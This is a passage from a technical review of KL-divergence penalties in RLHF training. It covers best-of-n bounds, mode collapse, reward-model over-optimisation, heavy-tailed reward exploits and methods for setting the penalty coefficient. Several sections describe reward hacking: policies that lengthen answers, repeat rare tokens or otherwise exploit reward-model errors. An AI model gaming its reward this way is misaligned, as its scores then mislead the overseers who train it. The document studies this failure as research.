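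The formula is also only an upper bound. Several papers had used it as an equality before *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is a bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n sampling picks the better one nearly every time. This at most doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

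The formula also overstates the KL divergence in the rare-response example. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, 693,000 draws produce exactly the policy that lies 6.2 nats from the reference, but the formula gives 12.4. If the other responses had different scores, best-of-n would also favour the best of those, and the true divergence would be higher.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much less than one. For n = 1,000, every response must have a probability far below one in a million. Most long responses easily meet this condition. For example, a 200-token response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ even if each token had a 90% chance. For one-word answers, the formula can give a value that is far too high.

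Almost any particular paragraph, even an ordinary one, has a probability below the one in a million used in the example. Exploration depends on the total probability of all the responses that share a good idea, however they word it.

### When the reference probability is zero

As in REPS, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward, because any policy that produced it would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains language models to match a known distribution of answers. The divergence would also be infinite when that distribution contains zeros, so *MaD-RL* replaces them with small positive values.

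Language models rarely assign a response zero probability. Their last step, the softmax function, exponentiates a finite score for every token in the vocabulary, so every token, and therefore every response, has a positive probability. But *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct responses are so unlikely that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling". Even after 8,192 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.04%.

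Sampling settings can give a response zero chance of being generated even when the model assigns it a positive probability. Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step to avoid nonsense, so a response that contains one of those tokens never appears in the training data.

In robot control, a reference policy with too little spread can give near-zero probability to actions even slightly away from its mean. If the reference and the new policy are both normal distributions with standard deviation s, and their means differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2s²). A shift of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when s is 0.1 and 50 nats when s is 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the reference's spread shrank towards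 zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed down or failed. The average actions stayed the same throughout, so the shrinking spread alone caused these problems.

Reversing the order of the KL divergence changes the price of a rare response. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π):

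$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this penalty, the one-in-a-million response needs an advantage of only about 2β to reach a probability of one half, compared with 13.8β under the usual penalty. The optimum can even include responses with zero reference probability, provided they score higher than everything the reference can write. But a policy that starts from the reference still needs a million draws to find the rare response.

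### Less variety at the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with diversity. Dividing one response's optimal probability by another's removes Z and leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

If two answers A and B have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β is. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.09, another correct answer 0.01, and wrong answers 0.90 in total. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and a very small β, the optimal probabilities are close to 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Both correct answers become about ten times as likely, so the first is still nine times as likely as the second.

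A small β magnifies even slight differences in reward. If two responses have equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value.

When the better response is also the rarer one, β determines which one the optimal policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. In one group of good outputs, each had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%. In another, each had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the trained policy favoured the more common group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

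This concentration amplifies the majority's preference when evaluators disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the reference model produces both equally often. Evaluators prefer A by 1.5 to 1, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces A over B at odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which means it produces A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way.

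It traces the effect to the KL penalty using one coefficient for two parts. One part favours responses that are likely under the reference, and the other favours variety in general (entropy). Its method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for an added entropy bonus shows what extra weight on variety does. If the bonus has the same coefficient as the KL penalty, the optimum uses the square root of each reference probability, so odds of a million to one against a response shrink to a thousand to one. But this also makes rare nonsense more likely and halves the effect of any difference in reward.

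The KL penalty reduces this loss of variety compared with no penalty at all, but little variety remains at the small values of β that GX-Chen and colleagues consider. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. That is true in the strict sense, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is too small to matter in practice.

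### When training collapses further than the formula predicts

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

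They present this as support for their theory, but it fits only partly. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. It doesn't produce only one of the two numbers, and it never favours 2, as the remaining runs apparently did. Something in the training process must have taken these runs past the optimum.

A likely reason is that a weak penalty does little to keep the ratio from changing. Suppose the base model answered 1 80% of the time. Always answering 1 would give a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of 0.0002 units of reward. An accidental imbalance in a few batches could easily outweigh that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term and says the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability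 of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another explanation, which applies when the model can't represent the ideal optimum exactly and training can only reach policies near it. Suppose it can reach either a varied policy that is right 95% of the time and lies 0.5 nats from the reference, or a narrow one that is right 99% of the time and lies 3 nats away. The objective is accuracy minus β times this distance, so the narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.016. The ideal optimum would be both accurate and varied, but when β is this small, the narrow policy's four extra points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty.

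Results from Wu and colleagues also point to the training process. They studied reasoning models that learn from an automatic answer checker, with a reward of 1 or 0. With this reward, the ideal optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor of at least one, so the chance of solving a question in a given number of attempts can't fall. In practice it often did. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, since the trained model can easily miss a question that the base model solves once in thousands of attempts. ProRL also replaces its reference from time to time, so it isn't a clean test of a fixed penalty, but the fixed-reference formula alone can't explain the losses.

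To make the optimum itself more varied, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes all the responses in a batch that score above a threshold and picks the one the reference finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

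The added term exactly offsets the reference's higher probability for z, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the integer task, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions, sampling ten answers to each. RLOO is a standard policy-gradient method without the change.

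| Training method | Training reward | Score from a different reward model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL order | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL order | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The gains in variety are modest, and all the trained models scored below the base model on a measure of how much their answers differed in meaning. In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure.

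MARA depends heavily on the reward model being right about unusual responses. If the reward model wrongly scores a strange response above the threshold, MARA removes the penalty that would have kept that response rare. MARA also adjusts the rewards only of responses that the policy has sampled, so a one-in-a-million response gets no bonus until the policy happens to sample it.

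## Why the limit exists: reward models fail away from their data

A reward model's scores are usually about right for responses like those in its training comparisons, but it has to extrapolate for other responses. Training a policy on these scores also favours responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This makes free exploration riskier with a learned reward than with a known one.

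Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves on the training measure, even on new prompts, but that measure no longer matches what people want. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

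### How training finds the errors

Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. Selecting high-scoring responses then favors both higher quality and positive errors. If quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the score comes from higher quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this result and points out that such errors can slow progress but can't reverse it, because a higher score still means higher quality on average.

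Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better without limit, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. They think failures of this kind cause most of the decline in their experiments.

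*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) examines how a reward model's error affects a single update. Many algorithms compare each response's score with the average of a group and make the response more likely if it is above average. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 1, 2 and 3. If the reward model overrates the worst one by 3, the scores are 4, 2 and 3, with an average of 3. The update makes the worst response more likely and does not reinforce the best one. The paper's method gives less weight to responses that would move from one side of the average to the other if the reward model changed slightly. It beat the alternatives in most of the paper's tests.

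### Measuring the decline with a simulated evaluator

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and evaluated those policies with the gold model.

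In both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's score set to zero, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

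To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative, a − b ln d − b, to zero. This gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20 nats.

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
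| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

The curve is quite flat near the top. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the gain, and continuing to twice the best value loses about 7%. At 200 nats, however, the policy is worse than before training.

With a better reward model, the score peaks at a much higher KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed about the same for all sizes of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the models grew. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the best score from 1.79 to 3.09. The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The safe distance therefore seems to depend mainly on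 the reward model and its data.

More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how a and b depend on it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on them four times gave 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

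One KL value can't serve as a safe limit for every method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The two methods' results were more similar when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for true quality. These methods don't train a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

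The gold model also makes errors. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the best of 30,000 was a remark about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiments measure the gap between two reward models, and the gap between a reward model and human judgment may well be larger.

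### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a reference penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run at that point. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score.

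If this holds generally, the penalty protects the policy only by limiting how far it moves from the reference, and doesn't lead it to better responses within that distance. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and later evidence is mixed. Lambert states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from lowering β during training than from keeping it fixed, and better still from resetting the reference. The route the policy takes therefore probably matters too.

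PPO's limit on each update also slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues observed less over-optimisation with this indirect effect than with an explicit KL penalty, but couldn't explain why.

In either case, the reward model's errors remain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for correcting the reward itself.

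### Fresh comparisons extend the safe distance

Collecting new comparisons is the most direct way to correct it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

They found that for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size, while the KL divergence grows with its square. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the KL divergence. They speculated that in this range, training mostly selects among things the model already does, and that a departure from this relationship might mean the model is learning new behaviour.

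To find when reward model scores stop being trustworthy, "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" split its preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It optimised the policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can't reveal errors that both models share, and ratings from human workers improved by less than the reward model predicted.

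Anthropic's reference penalty did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so it usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

A policy can move away from the data in one respect but not in another, as happened in an earlier version of the project. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range. It recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The workers had been choosing the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. A single KL divergence for the whole policy doesn't reveal this imbalance.

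Anthropic's remedy was to have workers compare responses from its best policies, roughly every week. It added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. It also deployed several versions at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied.

A controlled experiment varied the source of the comparisons while keeping their number fixed. Two policies each learned from about 44,000 comparisons, with all other settings the same. The first policy's comparisons were mostly between responses from early models, while the second's were divided equally among the early models, best-of-n sampling and the updated policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy.

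*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* gives a mathematical reason why the source matters. Its bound on the error in a policy's expected reward is

$$\text{error} \le C \times \text{(root-mean-square error on the training data)}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}}$$

when the prompts are the same in both places. C is 1 if the policy matches the source of the comparisons, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data.

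The new policy in the first section's example raises a response's probability from 1% to 50%. If all the comparisons come from the original policy, C is 5.0, so a typical error of 0.05 on the training data could become 0.25 under the new policy. If half of the comparisons come from the new policy, C falls to 1.15 and the bound on the error falls to 0.057, provided the reward model fits the mixed data equally well. With an equal mixture, C is at most 1.41 for any new policy, because no response can be more than twice as common in the new policy as in the data.

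The full bound has two further parts, one for the limited number of prompts and responses and one for the common practice of clipping extreme values when estimating the KL divergence. Generating more responses reduces only the sampling part, so more computing power can't make up for comparisons from the wrong region. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives related bounds for linear reward models by studying how stable the training algorithm is.

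How far the policy can safely move and how much it explores therefore depend on each other. The policy has to produce new responses before anyone can compare them, but it can only move towards them safely if the reward model already scores them roughly correctly. The region where the reward model is reliable hardly grows under a very tight limit. If the limit is very loose, the policy may exploit one error in the reward model and produce little else, and labelling those responses would correct only that error.

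Gao and colleagues estimate the gain from alternating between training the policy and collecting new labels. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, their formula predicts a gold score b d ln k higher than in a single stage. With the constants used above, covering a distance of 10 in one stage gives a score of 0.79, while two stages of 5 give 1.78 each, or 3.56 in total.

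This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. In Anthropic's data, the final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of comparisons from the early models but only 67% from the updated policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so later stages may need more comparisons to make the same progress.

### How the safe distance grows with the number of comparisons

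Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the rule for data that Gao and colleagues lacked. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed quality. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of m such responses is expected to exceed the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. A KL limit of K nats separately restricts the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows like

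$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Once K exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, the comparisons contain no further information to guide the policy. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only 2.3 nats. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons increases the achievable gain by about 15%.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while M itself explained 57%. The same pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, so that experiment doesn't establish that the square root is needed, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

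The result gives little guidance on the exact KL limit to use with PPO, because Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples. Their theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of quality. Always giving a one-in-a-million response takes a KL of 13.8 nats, which by this rule would need on the order of a million relevant comparisons. Choosing comparisons based on earlier answers might need far fewer, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

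### When a small KL divergence is not safe

A KL limit can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the reference, but no better true quality than the reference. This contradicts the assumption, used so far, that a policy close to the reference can't do much harm.

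Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and is independent of true quality. A new policy raises the total probability of responses with errors above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities among those responses or among the rest. As t increases, the policy produces these responses less often, but each one adds more to the average score. These effects offset each other, so in every row of this table the average score rises by about 15 while true quality stays the same.

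| Error above | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.020 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 16.1 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no choice of β penalizes this exploit heavily. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the change in the second row would require a KL divergence of 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues expect that an adaptive controller that holds the KL divergence at a target would also fail, because the policy can exploit rarer and more extreme errors at the same KL divergence.

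Training may never find these policies. The second row requires responses that the reference produces once in a billion attempts, so training is unlikely to sample them. This protects the policy here, although it also keeps training from finding rare good responses. The protection disappears if training can reach the second row's responses in stages, for instance through answers that become steadily longer.

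Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text appeared light-tailed. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03, so the exploit wasn't worthwhile. However, their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A limit on the reward would rule out heavy tails.

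Light tails aren't enough either if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model misjudges only mediocre responses, meaning those within 1 of the average. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, a score of 6 is about 300,000 times as likely to come from an overrated mediocre response as from one whose quality is actually 6. Pushing for ever higher scores then returns average quality to where it began. They suspect that such dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

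Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a few very large ratios count for much more. In the table, it rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. It also equals 2 ln C when the comparisons come from the reference, so limiting it limits the reward error in the earlier bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit keeps the gain in score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, it kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

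Rényi divergence, the stricter measure, also restricts exploration more. Raising the probability of the good one-in-a-million response to 50% produces a Rényi divergence of 12.4 nats, twice the KL divergence. Both measures depend only on the probabilities, so making a rare good response more likely increases them as much as doing the same for an equally rare error.

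## How the size of the constraint is set and adjusted

A KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 can keep a policy close to the reference model in one run and barely affect it in another. β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the software calculates the divergence.

### Units

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, because that policy depends on the reward r and β only through the ratio r/β. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy scores 10 higher than the reference on average, and its KL divergence from the reference is 50 nats. If the reward model's scores were all twice as large, the KL divergence at the same β would be 200 nats.

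The scale of a learned reward can change whenever the reward model is refitted, so Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. With this scaling, β = 0.1 means that each nat of KL divergence subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the reward.

Some algorithms rescale the reward signal later, when they compute advantages. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a model to write database queries. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The KL penalty enters the loss after this division, so doubling all the rewards has no effect. However, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, measured in raw reward, varies between prompts and is larger where the responses earned very different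 rewards.

In other cases the scale of the reward signal is unknown. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the log-ratio of a teacher's probabilities after reinforcement learning to its probabilities before. By the formula behind DPO, this log-ratio equals the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's KL coefficient β, plus a constant. For the same reward, a teacher trained to the optimum at β = 0.01 gives a signal ten times as large as one trained at β = 0.1, and β can't be determined from the two saved models. The method therefore adjusts the student's KL coefficient during training, using the sign of the average signal.

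Papers also differ in whether they report KL divergence per response or per token. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats per response on their sentiment task, where every response had 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token. *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains a model that analyses images and video, and aims for 0.15 nats per token. That would be 3.6 nats on a 24-token response, much stricter than Ziegler's target, and 150 nats on a 1,000-token response.

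The effect of a given β depends on whether the software sums or averages the KL penalties over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual PPO set-up for language models, in which each token is an action and the return includes KL penalties as well as the reward model's score. If the software sums the penalties over a 24-token response, a total divergence of 10 nats lowers the return by 1.0 at β = 0.1. If it averages them instead, the same divergence lowers the return by 0.042, and β has to be 2.4 to have the same effect.

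### Choosing a fixed β from a sweep

The most direct way to choose β is to train policies at several values of β and plot each policy's quality against its KL divergence from the reference. The upper edge of the plot is the reward–KL frontier. On the ideal frontier, the slope at each point equals the β that produces that point, so at the optimal policy for β = 0.1, reward rises by 0.1 units per nat. In the normal example above, the first nat raises the score by 1.41 and the fiftieth by only 0.10.

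A trained policy can fall well short of this frontier. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal frontier for a small model and a known sentiment reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, their policies were clearly below it, and longer training closed most of the gap. A poor result at one β may therefore mean only that the run was too short. At large KL divergences, the estimate requires too many samples to be practical, because the reference rarely produces the responses that are likely under a policy far from it.

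The quality score has to come from a judge that was not used in training. The training reward model's score tends to keep rising during over-optimisation, so choosing β by that score would usually select the lowest value in the sweep. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on human preference data at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They then used a separate ranking model, PairRM, to compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in held-out data.

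Even held-out evaluations can give different answers about which setting is best. Lee and colleagues compared their own method, ε-DPO, with TR-DPO, a version of DPO that updates its reference during training. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO had the higher win rate, 46.4% to 43.5%, after correction for answer length. Without the correction, the better of two TR-DPO variants was ahead, 47.2% to 44.9%. A sweep scored on raw win rate may therefore favor a setting because it produces longer answers.

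Sweeps are expensive because each β needs its own run. Lee and colleagues use an earlier result that gives a cheap approximation. If π_β is the optimal policy at β, the optimal policy at β/λ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Mixing a trained model with its reference model can imitate training at a different β. The match is exact when the mixing is applied to the probabilities of whole responses. In practice, the mixing is applied to token scores (logits) at each step, adding λ times the trained model's scores to 1 − λ times the reference's, and the match is only approximate. From a model trained at β = 0.1, λ = 2 imitates β = 0.05 and λ = ½ imitates β = 0.2. The mixture can strengthen or weaken the changes training has already made, but it can't show what a run at a lower β would have discovered by sampling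 different responses.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched starting KL coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run whose final KL divergence from the original model exceeded 20, because higher divergence had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This cruder rule needs no judge, but its cutoff has to be found again for each new model, task and response length.

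### Holding the KL divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let a controller adjust β after each step. The controller computes a relative error e, which is the gap between the current KL divergence and the target, divided by the target. It limits e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and then sets

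$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}$$

If the policy's KL divergence is twice the target, the relative error is 1, which the controller clips to 0.2. With a gain of 0.1, β then rises by 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps. Because of the clipping, β rises no faster at ten times the target. At 10% above the target, it rises by 1% per step. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2, which shortens the doubling time to about 18 steps.

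A KL target removes the dependence on the reward scale. If all the rewards double, β eventually doubles too and the policy ends up in the same place, much as the temperature in REPS adjusts to a fixed δ. But someone still has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Their labellers judged only style, and the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the right target depended partly on what the labellers had been told to ignore.

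The slow response can also cause the KL divergence to overshoot its target. A run starts at zero divergence, so β falls by 2% per step until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 steps, β drops to 13% of its starting value. The policy then passes the target under a very weak penalty, and β needs about another 100 steps to recover.

Something similar may have happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where PPO with an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05. The reward began to fall midway through training, which the paper attributes to the policy moving so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. PPO was the baseline for a competing method, so its settings may not have been the best available. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than the competing method, but with a much larger divergence.

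*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β at each step by exp(α(KL − KL_target)) and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum prevents β from becoming too small early in the run. Because the formula uses the absolute error, KL − KL_target, a large excess produces a large correction, but the right value of α depends on whether KL is counted per token or per response.

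According to Lambert, practitioners have gone back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning omit the KL term. TRL, a widely used training library, included Ziegler's controller for years and then dropped it in a rewrite.

### Faster controllers

A controller for the update bound can react much more quickly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* proposes penalizing the KL divergence from the old policy and adjusting the penalty coefficient, β, after each update. β doubles if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. A starting value that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 takes ten updates to correct, so the initial choice hardly matters. Such large corrections are less risky here because every update starts from zero divergence, whereas distance from a fixed reference builds up over many updates and β can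 affect it only gradually.

The PPO paper compared these options on seven simulated robot tasks with known rewards. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task.

| Limit on each update | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Fixed β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Adjusted β | KL target of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
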